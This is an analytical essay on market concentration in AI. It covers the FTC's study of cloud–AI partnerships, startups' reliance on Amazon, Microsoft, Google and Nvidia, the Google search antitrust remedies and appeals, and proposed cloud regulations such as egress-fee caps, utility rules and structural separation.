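In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI. Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. The FTC used a legal power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied information until September 2024, and FTC staff published their study in January 2025.

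Besides shares and spending commitments, the staff found terms that gave cloud companies a close view of their partners' business. One cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends. One planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models, and one described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Such conflicts are to be expected when a supplier also sells a rival product. In return, the developers got discounted computing, engineering help and access to the cloud companies' customers.

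Some terms also affected how developers could release their models. In at least one partnership, the developer couldn't offer a new model on its own service before the model was available on the partner's cloud, or sell a substantially better version directly. This is the closest example in the study to the steering that Montoya and her co-authors fear, though control over when and where a model is sold is much weaker than control over what it does.

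The FTC staff blacked out confidential details and often wrote "at least one" partnership, so a reader usually can't tell which company agreed to what. They had documents from five companies and none from the startups or cloud providers outside the partnerships. They said that judging the effect on competition was beyond the study's scope. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, was less cautious in the agency's press release, saying that such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive startups of key inputs.

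Ferguson (2025) voted to publish the study but objected, in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, to its section on possible future effects. Fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined him. He is right that a quick study of three partnerships couldn't support broad conclusions, which is why he thought readers should skip that section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". But he also wanted the FTC to stop large technology companies from controlling AI innovators to blunt a competitive threat, so he shared much of the underlying worry.

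### How many startups depend on the three clouds

The FTC chose to study the largest partnerships, so its findings can't show what is typical. SOMO looked at the 12 most valuable startups developing generative AI, using data up to June 2025. It found that 11 used Nvidia's chips, 10 relied on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for infrastructure, and 9 sold their models through those companies' platforms.

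This supports Radsch and Montoya's general claim, but not its literal wording, which would cover every AI startup. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, mostly avoided large technology companies other than Nvidia. It built a modest data centre and rented more capacity from Oracle and others. Elon Musk's xAI built a very large data centre in Memphis. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, trained a model called Bloom on a French public supercomputer. SOMO concludes that such alternatives suit only small projects or the very rich.

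The sample is only 12 companies, so one different answer changes a percentage by eight points. A count of suppliers also doesn't show whether a company rents some extra capacity from Amazon or could not operate without it. And SOMO isn't neutral, since it has joined the Open Markets Institute in asking the European Commission to investigate a Google acquisition. But it is fairly easy to check who uses which supplier, and the pattern is strong enough that a few corrections wouldn't reverse it.

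### What had changed by 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now have much more bargaining power than a typical startup. Goldstein and Salib cite a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI in February 2026 that included Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Anthropic raised $30 billion the same month, nearly four times Amazon's total investment in the company by then. Neither company needs any single hyperscaler's money the way it might have in 2023.

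Both have also loosened their dependence on one cloud. OpenAI's original agreement with Microsoft prohibited it from using other providers, but by mid-2025, according to SOMO, a renegotiated agreement let it go elsewhere if Microsoft declined the work. Anthropic has both Amazon and Google as investors and suppliers, and each has its own chips to promote. One cloud company told FTC staff that its partnership would help ensure that a major developer didn't train only on a competitor's chips, which suggests that such a developer has some bargaining power.

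OpenAI and Anthropic remain tied to the hyperscalers in other ways. FitzGerald reports that Microsoft owns 27 percent of OpenAI and has rights to its technology until 2032, that Google owns 14 percent of Anthropic, and that Anthropic has committed to using Amazon's Trainium chips. Still, Radsch and Montoya's description of dependent startups now fits smaller developers better than it fits these two.

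New cloud companies have widened the choice of suppliers too. The AI specialists CoreWeave and Nebius were among the first to receive Nvidia's latest system, Vera Rubin, alongside Google, Microsoft and Oracle. But in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, Shilov (2026) puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, $150 billion more than its supply commitments alone. Developers can use a newcomer instead of Amazon, but they still depend on Nvidia if the newcomer relies on it for support as well as chips.

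Nvidia is meanwhile moving closer to developers. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Jensen Huang (2026), then Nvidia's chief executive, announced in September that the company had agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, where more than 18 million people share AI models and data. In its November results, Nvidia still described the purchase as an agreement. Huang promised that developers wouldn't have to use Nvidia's chips and that the site would continue to support others, but he has since stepped down. Even if his successor keeps the promise, Nvidia could favour its own chips without requiring them, for instance by making popular models run well on them first.

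### Competition among models and competition in compute

The strongest argument that AI isn't heading for monopoly is about the models. A natural monopoly exists when one company can supply a whole market more cheaply than two could. AI might seem to fit, because a model is expensive to train but cheap to use for one more question.

Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, reply that training costs are small compared with the market. In their rough figures, a leading model costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run, and brings in more than $10 billion in revenue. Later developers can also catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, while the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better model for just over $5 million by late 2024. That figure excludes earlier research, but others can now build on the published methods. One estimate they cite is that training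 costs halve every eight months. At that rate, a $100 million model would cost $12.5 million to reproduce after two years.

They also doubt that the company with the most users will keep widening its lead. User data matters less now that developers improve models largely by training them on problems with checkable answers. Prices have also fallen. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (pieces of text) for its o3 model and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. They also think some temporary market power may be useful, because the prospect of profit encourages companies to invest in innovation.

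Goldstein and Salib estimate that open-weight models are about six months behind the best models, and many of them are free. A startup that dislikes OpenAI's terms can therefore switch to a model that would have been among the best six months earlier.

Even if all of this is true, Montoya and her colleagues could still be right about compute. A free model has to run on somebody's chips, and in Goldstein and Salib's example, running a model costs five times as much as training it. If developers compete until their prices barely cover their costs, customers still pay Nvidia's margin, because it is one of those costs. Goldstein and Salib largely concede the point. They limit their argument to models, say that chips and cloud look substantially more concentrated, and leave out vertical integration. They also imagine AI companies keeping only 1 percent of enormous revenues, and accept that a powerful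 company elsewhere in the supply chain could take the gains.

But a cloud company would have to refuse or disadvantage some developers to decide which models succeed, and so far the hyperscalers have often hosted competing models instead. Microsoft hurried to offer DeepSeek's models although they competed with OpenAI's, and agreed to host xAI's while Musk was suing it. Presumably it expected to earn more by selling computing to everyone than by protecting its partner OpenAI. A severe chip shortage would weaken that incentive, since Microsoft and OpenAI can't use the chips that Microsoft rents to rivals.

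## Platform power, the Google case and the proposed remedies

Cloud companies have often hosted models that compete with their own, because the customer pays for the computing either way. A company has more reason to favour its own AI in consumer products. A phone has room for many apps, but usually only one assistant answers when the owner holds down a button. Montoya's 2025 writing is mostly about platform power in consumer products and the US court case over Google's search monopoly.

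### How a search monopoly can carry over into AI

The simplest route is for Google to invest its search profits in AI developers. In *Felled by the Deregulatory Headwinds*, Kate Brennan (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that only the largest companies can bear the cost and risk of such investments, and that search profits are central to Google's ability to do so. She put Google's investments in Anthropic at $3 billion. Montoya puts Google's payments to Apple, for making Google the default search engine on its devices, at $18 billion a year, so two months of those payments would have covered the investments. Search profits are a large advantage, but a developer can evidently compete without them, since OpenAI raised $110 billion in February 2026 without a search monopoly.

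Google also controls the way many people reach the internet. It required makers of Android phones to preload its Chrome browser and to stop users from uninstalling it. Android runs on about 40 percent of US smartphones, and the Apple deal covered nearly all the rest. Google could promote Gemini, its AI assistant, in the same way. In *Taking Stock of the Google Search Remedies Trial* (Lima-Strong, 2025), an interview with two experts, Montoya pointed to testimony from OpenAI and the AI search company Perplexity that phone companies were discussing deals with them only because the court case might end Google's contracts.

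The other expert was Joseph Coniglio of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from Google. He replied that ChatGPT had grown without the government's help and that OpenAI had beaten Google to a deal with Apple. That is strong evidence that OpenAI can compete without help, but a startup without a famous product may still need a phone maker to help its assistant reach users.

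Geoffrey Manne (2025), in *Avoiding Misguided Remedies in the Google Search Antitrust Case*, doubts that defaults matter so much. In 2016 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tried changing its default search engine from Google to Microsoft's Bing. Bing had kept only 42 percent of the searches by the twelfth day, and its share later fell to between 20 and 35 percent. Most people evidently went back to Google. But Google handled about 90 percent of US searches, so Bing probably owed much of even a 20 percent share to being the default.

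Montoya thinks Google's search monopoly also gives it an advantage in grounding, where a chatbot looks up web pages before it answers. She also said that Google can outbid AI rivals for content, and that several search engines lost access to the discussion site Reddit after Reddit signed a deal with Google. Danielle Coffey, who heads the publishers' association News/Media Alliance, complained in its *Court Remedies Ruling in Google Antitrust Case* that publishers have to let Google use their work in its AI products to stay in its search results. Most publishers depend too heavily on Google search to refuse, though they would lose fairly little by turning away a startup.

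### The case up to the remedies trial

The Justice Department and eleven states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024, after a nine-week trial, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising, mainly through contracts that made it the default on phones and browsers. Coniglio stressed that Mehta found that Google had acquired its monopoly lawfully, which makes it harder to treat everything Google earned from search as illegal gains. Montoya accepted that nobody can name the day the illegal gains began, but she regards two decades of Google's business as built on monopoly power.

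In November 2024 the Justice Department proposed that Google sell Chrome and give up any stake in a rival AI company. In March 2025, under the Trump administration, it kept the Chrome proposal but replaced the sale of AI stakes with a requirement that Google give notice of future AI investments. This would have added to the existing US requirement that companies report large mergers in advance. Notice gives officials time to object to a deal but doesn't itself block it.

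Brennan called the new version significantly weaker. Radsch was more positive in the Open Markets Institute's *Trump DOJ Advances Google Chrome Divestiture Remedy*, and said that notice still showed the need for "special vigilance". In *DOJ Sets Record Straight of What's Needed to Dismantle Google's Search Monopoly*, Montoya supported public oversight of Google's AI investments. She was concerned that Google could use its illegal gains to protect its current monopoly or create new ones. All of this was milder than the 2023 report, which called for reversing such deals.

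### The argument over selling Chrome

Montoya concedes that Chrome was not at the center of Google's illegal conduct. She still wants Google to sell it, because it brings more than four billion users to Google's search engine and collects data that Google uses well beyond search. An independent owner could choose Chrome's search engine, or an AI alternative, on grounds other than Google's profits.

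Google replied that Chrome depends on so many of its other technologies that nobody else could run it. Montoya answers that Google chose to connect its products this way. She points out that Google Search existed for a decade before Chrome, and that Google moved hundreds of engineers to the buyer when it sold its Motorola Home division in 2012. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Technical Feasibility of Divesting Google Chrome* (2025) supports her on the engineering, concluding that a new owner could keep the browser competitive without Google's proprietary technology, as Brave and Microsoft's Edge already do with the same open-source code.

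Funding a separate Chrome is a harder problem. The Justice Department wanted to bar Chrome's new owner from taking search payments from Google. Manne warns that Chrome might then need to show advertising in the browser or charge users. Open Web Advocacy, a web developers' group, made a similar objection in *Industry Voices Caution Against DOJ's Plan to Force Sale of Chrome*, although it agreed that Google had abused its monopoly. It estimated that a forced sale, together with a ban on search deals with smaller browsers, could cut investment in the web's underlying technology by 70 percent. Montoya says that the new owner must be able to maintain Chrome and build a viable model, whether for profit or not, but she doesn't explain where the money would come from.

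A rich buyer could pay for Chrome with money from its other business. OpenAI and Perplexity both told the court they were interested in buying it. But either company could then promote its own AI in a browser with billions of users, so the sale would move the conflict of interest to a new company.

On security, Montoya replies that Chrome has a poor record on privacy. She cites a settlement over its "incognito" mode, in which Google agreed to delete data from 136 million users. That is a good reason to distrust Google with personal data, but a browser can give its owner too much user data and still protect users well against hackers. The Knight-Georgetown Institute has a better answer, which is that a court could order Google to provide any support the new owner needed.

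Montoya and Manne also disagree about whether past antitrust cases helped. She credits the breakup of the telephone company AT&T in the 1980s with more varied innovation and the growth of mobile phones. He cites a 2001 review by the economist Robert Crandall, which found very little evidence that major US monopolization cases had helped competition or consumers. AT&T is a single example, and nobody can observe what would have happened to any of these companies without a breakup, so neither argument settles what would happen to Chrome.

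### Mehta's remedy and his reasons

On 2 September 2025 Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) adds that he also rejected a possible later sale of Android. The Department of Justice lists what it did win:

- Google may not make exclusive deals to distribute Search, Chrome, its Assistant or the Gemini app.
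- It may not make a phone company take one Google app in order to get another.
- It may not make payments conditional on keeping these products in place for more than a year.
- It has to share some search data with qualified competitors and sell them search results and advertisements.

The department's list does not include advance notice of AI investments, which the department had defended in its May 2025 brief (Department of Justice, 2025). Google can also keep paying for default positions, as long as the deals aren't exclusive.

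Generative AI was central to Mehta's reasoning. *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* (Lima-Strong, 2025) quotes him as saying that it "changed the course of this case". Tens of millions of people were already asking chatbots for information they would once have searched for. Mehta described the AI market as highly competitive, with many well-funded new companies that had won some distribution deals. Google's models had no distinct advantage in accuracy or on other technical tests, and he had seen no evidence that Google's user data made its AI answers better than its rivals'.

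He also thought that judges should be humble about redesigning an industry (Rinehart, 2025, *Google Avoids Breakup but Faces New Data Sharing Requirements*). He found sweeping remedies such as a breakup hard to justify because AI was changing the market so fast (Hughes Hubbard & Reed, *Court Issues Remedies Ruling in United States v. Google Search Case*). Douglas Melamed (2025), in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, mostly praised the decision and agreed that a breakup would have been wrong.

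The day after the ruling, Brennan said in a statement that Mehta had treated generative AI as a "magic solution" without seriously examining Google's power at every stage of AI. Barry Lynn said in *Open Markets Responds to Google Search Remedies Decision* (2025) that the order did nothing to right Google's wrongs.

Lynn goes too far, since the order does restrict how Google can distribute Gemini. Mehta said he wanted to keep Google's dominance in search from carrying over into AI, so he took the critics' main worry seriously. But his evidence that Google's models were no better than others only partly addresses that worry, because a company with an average product can still win if it can pay more for the best position on the phone.

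An example with invented figures shows why Google might keep winning such auctions. Suppose Google earns $10 a year from each user of a phone while it holds the default. If an AI company takes the default, it earns $3 and Google earns $5, because competition reduces the total. Google will pay up to $5 per user to keep the default, and the AI company can't profitably offer more than $3. In general, Google can outbid the AI company whenever its profit with the default is greater than the two companies' combined profit if Google loses it.

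A newcomer can win if its product is good enough to make the total larger. Mehta hoped for roughly this, but said he was prepared to reconsider a ban on payments if competition didn't recover. A ban would have drawbacks too, because according to Manne, Mozilla gets about 86 percent of its funding from its search deals with Google.

### The appeals

Mehta addressed the detailed terms of the final judgment that December, in a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 government enforcers asked the federal appeals court in Washington to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that Google otherwise remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted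 in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

Google wants the court to throw out the underlying monopoly finding. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports Google's argument that competing on the merits never breaks antitrust law. Google and the Justice Department jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

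### Making it easier to leave a cloud

The Google case covers only one company and mostly its consumer products. The proposals that Montoya has signed extend to the cloud. According to the Open Markets Institute, the 2023 report recommends that governments ban discrimination by gatekeepers, separate the cloud from the largest platforms and regulate it as a public utility, and reverse AI deals. It also calls for public rules on access to data that platforms collect through essential services, and for stricter enforcement of copyright. The 2024 article by Radsch and Montoya proposes caps on egress fees, interoperability standards and collective bargaining by newsrooms. Like the report, it supports utility regulation, but as a more ambitious step.

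A cap on egress fees is easy to enforce, but providers may recover the lost revenue by raising storage prices, which even customers who never move their data would pay. Interoperability standards would make clouds work together, so customers would have less software to rewrite when they switch. That rewriting is a larger obstacle than the fees, but the standards take more work than a cap. If regulators write the standards too narrowly, they could discourage providers from adding features that their rivals don't have.

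Europe has gone furthest in making it easier to switch cloud providers. The EU Data Act, as adopted in 2023, limits switching charges to the provider's costs and bans them from 12 January 2027. Providers can require no more than two months' notice and then normally have 30 days to complete the move. They may still charge customers who use several clouds at once for data transfers, but only at cost. The Act is stricter than the cap in the 2024 article and, unlike the voluntary changes at Amazon and Microsoft in Britain, is legally binding.

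The United States has no equivalent. Ramzanali (2026) calls on Congress to require free and timely transfers in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, an essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*. He compares this to the 1996 law that let Americans keep their phone numbers when they switched phone companies.

### Collective bargaining by newsrooms

Radsch and Montoya want news organisations to negotiate with cloud companies together, because a single newsroom is too small to get good terms. They point to laws in Australia and Canada that let publishers bargain jointly with Google and Meta over payment for news. Their proposal would use joint bargaining to lower newsrooms' costs rather than raise their income.

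A group of newsrooms might still be too small to have much leverage. Twenty organisations that each spent as much as the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project would bring a provider less than $3 million a year, which Amazon could easily do without. The group would probably need the mandatory bargaining that the article also mentions. Even mandatory bargaining can fail if the company withdraws instead, as Meta did in 2023 when it blocked news in Canada. If the newsrooms got their discount by committing to one provider for years, they would also find it harder to leave.

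### Non-discrimination and utility rules

A non-discrimination rule addresses the conflict of interest a cloud company has when it competes with its customers. Under such a rule, Google could not give its own AI products better terms on its cloud than it gives a rival developer. Ramzanali describes a duty to serve every customer on reasonable terms and a duty to treat customers equally, usually with published prices. In the interview, Montoya saw value in such rules for Google even without a breakup.

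The main drawback is the need for supervision. In a chip shortage, a regulator would have to judge whether a startup waited because the chips had run out or because the cloud company wanted them for its own model. A broad rule could also end useful discounts. Ramzanali would ban committed-spend discounts, although Britain's regulator found that they don't harm competition in their current form.

Utility regulation would add continuous oversight and possibly price controls. Radsch and Montoya hope it would keep costs at "market rates" and stop a provider from punishing journalists who report critically on it. The first aim is unclear, since their complaint is that a concentrated market charges too much. If they mean the prices a competitive market would produce, someone would have to estimate them for hundreds of services that change every year. The Open Markets Institute's later and more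 detailed report, *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, proposes a dedicated regulator, with regular audits and stress tests, and access for everyone on fair terms.

Such rules could protect the largest companies. If they cost every provider $20 million a year, that would be about 0.01% of sales for Amazon's cloud, which sells about $175 billion a year at the latest rate, but a fifth of sales for a provider with $100 million in revenue. Radsch and Montoya don't discuss this problem. The later report partly avoids it by targeting "systemically important" providers, which would presumably exempt small ones.

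No government has adopted all of the proposed remedies. Britain has so far proposed binding rules for Microsoft's business software but not for the cloud. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should fall under the EU's rules for digital gatekeepers.

### Separating the cloud from the platforms

The 2023 report proposes that the largest platforms no longer own cloud computing businesses. Ramzanali describes how the United States could do this. Congress would require Amazon, Microsoft and Google to sell their cloud businesses, and would bar cloud companies from owning AI models or applications that depend on their infrastructure. American law has separated railroads from coal mines and banks from commerce for similar reasons. An independent cloud company would have no model of its own to favour, so a regulator would have much less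 to supervise.

Separation wouldn't make the cloud market less concentrated, because the three clouds would keep the same market shares. Customers would still need help to switch. Separation could also end useful cooperation, for example between Google's chip designers and its AI researchers. Manne cites a review of the research which concluded that vertical integration usually benefits consumers.

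A separated cloud business seems less likely than a separated Chrome to lack money for investment. Ramzanali reports that the cloud brings in 66 percent of Amazon's profits, so after a split the rest of Amazon might have to cut back instead.

Courts are unlikely to order such a separation soon. US enforcers have lost all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. A separation would therefore probably require a new law.

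### Blocking or reversing AI investments

The 2023 report also recommends that governments undo gatekeepers' deals with AI developers and block similar ones. A gatekeeper would have to sell its shares in a developer or give up contract terms that let it influence the developer. This would deal most directly with the fear that cloud companies steer the startups they fund.

Manne objects that the remedy would discourage investment. Founders and early investors often hope to sell to a large company, and they may put less money into AI if a court could later reverse the sale. Montoya has argued that Google's monopoly helps it outbid others, but this doesn't address the concern that startups would lose a buyer. A narrower rule, such as a ban on exclusive cloud commitments, would keep that investment available.

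Reversing only one company's investments could make a developer more dependent on its other investors. If Google alone had to sell its shares in Anthropic and then lost interest in supplying it, Anthropic would depend more heavily on Amazon.

Governments have mostly moved away from this proposal. In March 2024, Radsch and Montoya took the US and European inquiries into AI partnerships as a sign that regulators were starting to act. Brennan reports that the European Commission ended its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI in June 2024, and that Britain's regulator ended its own in March 2025, two days before the Justice Department dropped its demand that Google sell its AI stakes.
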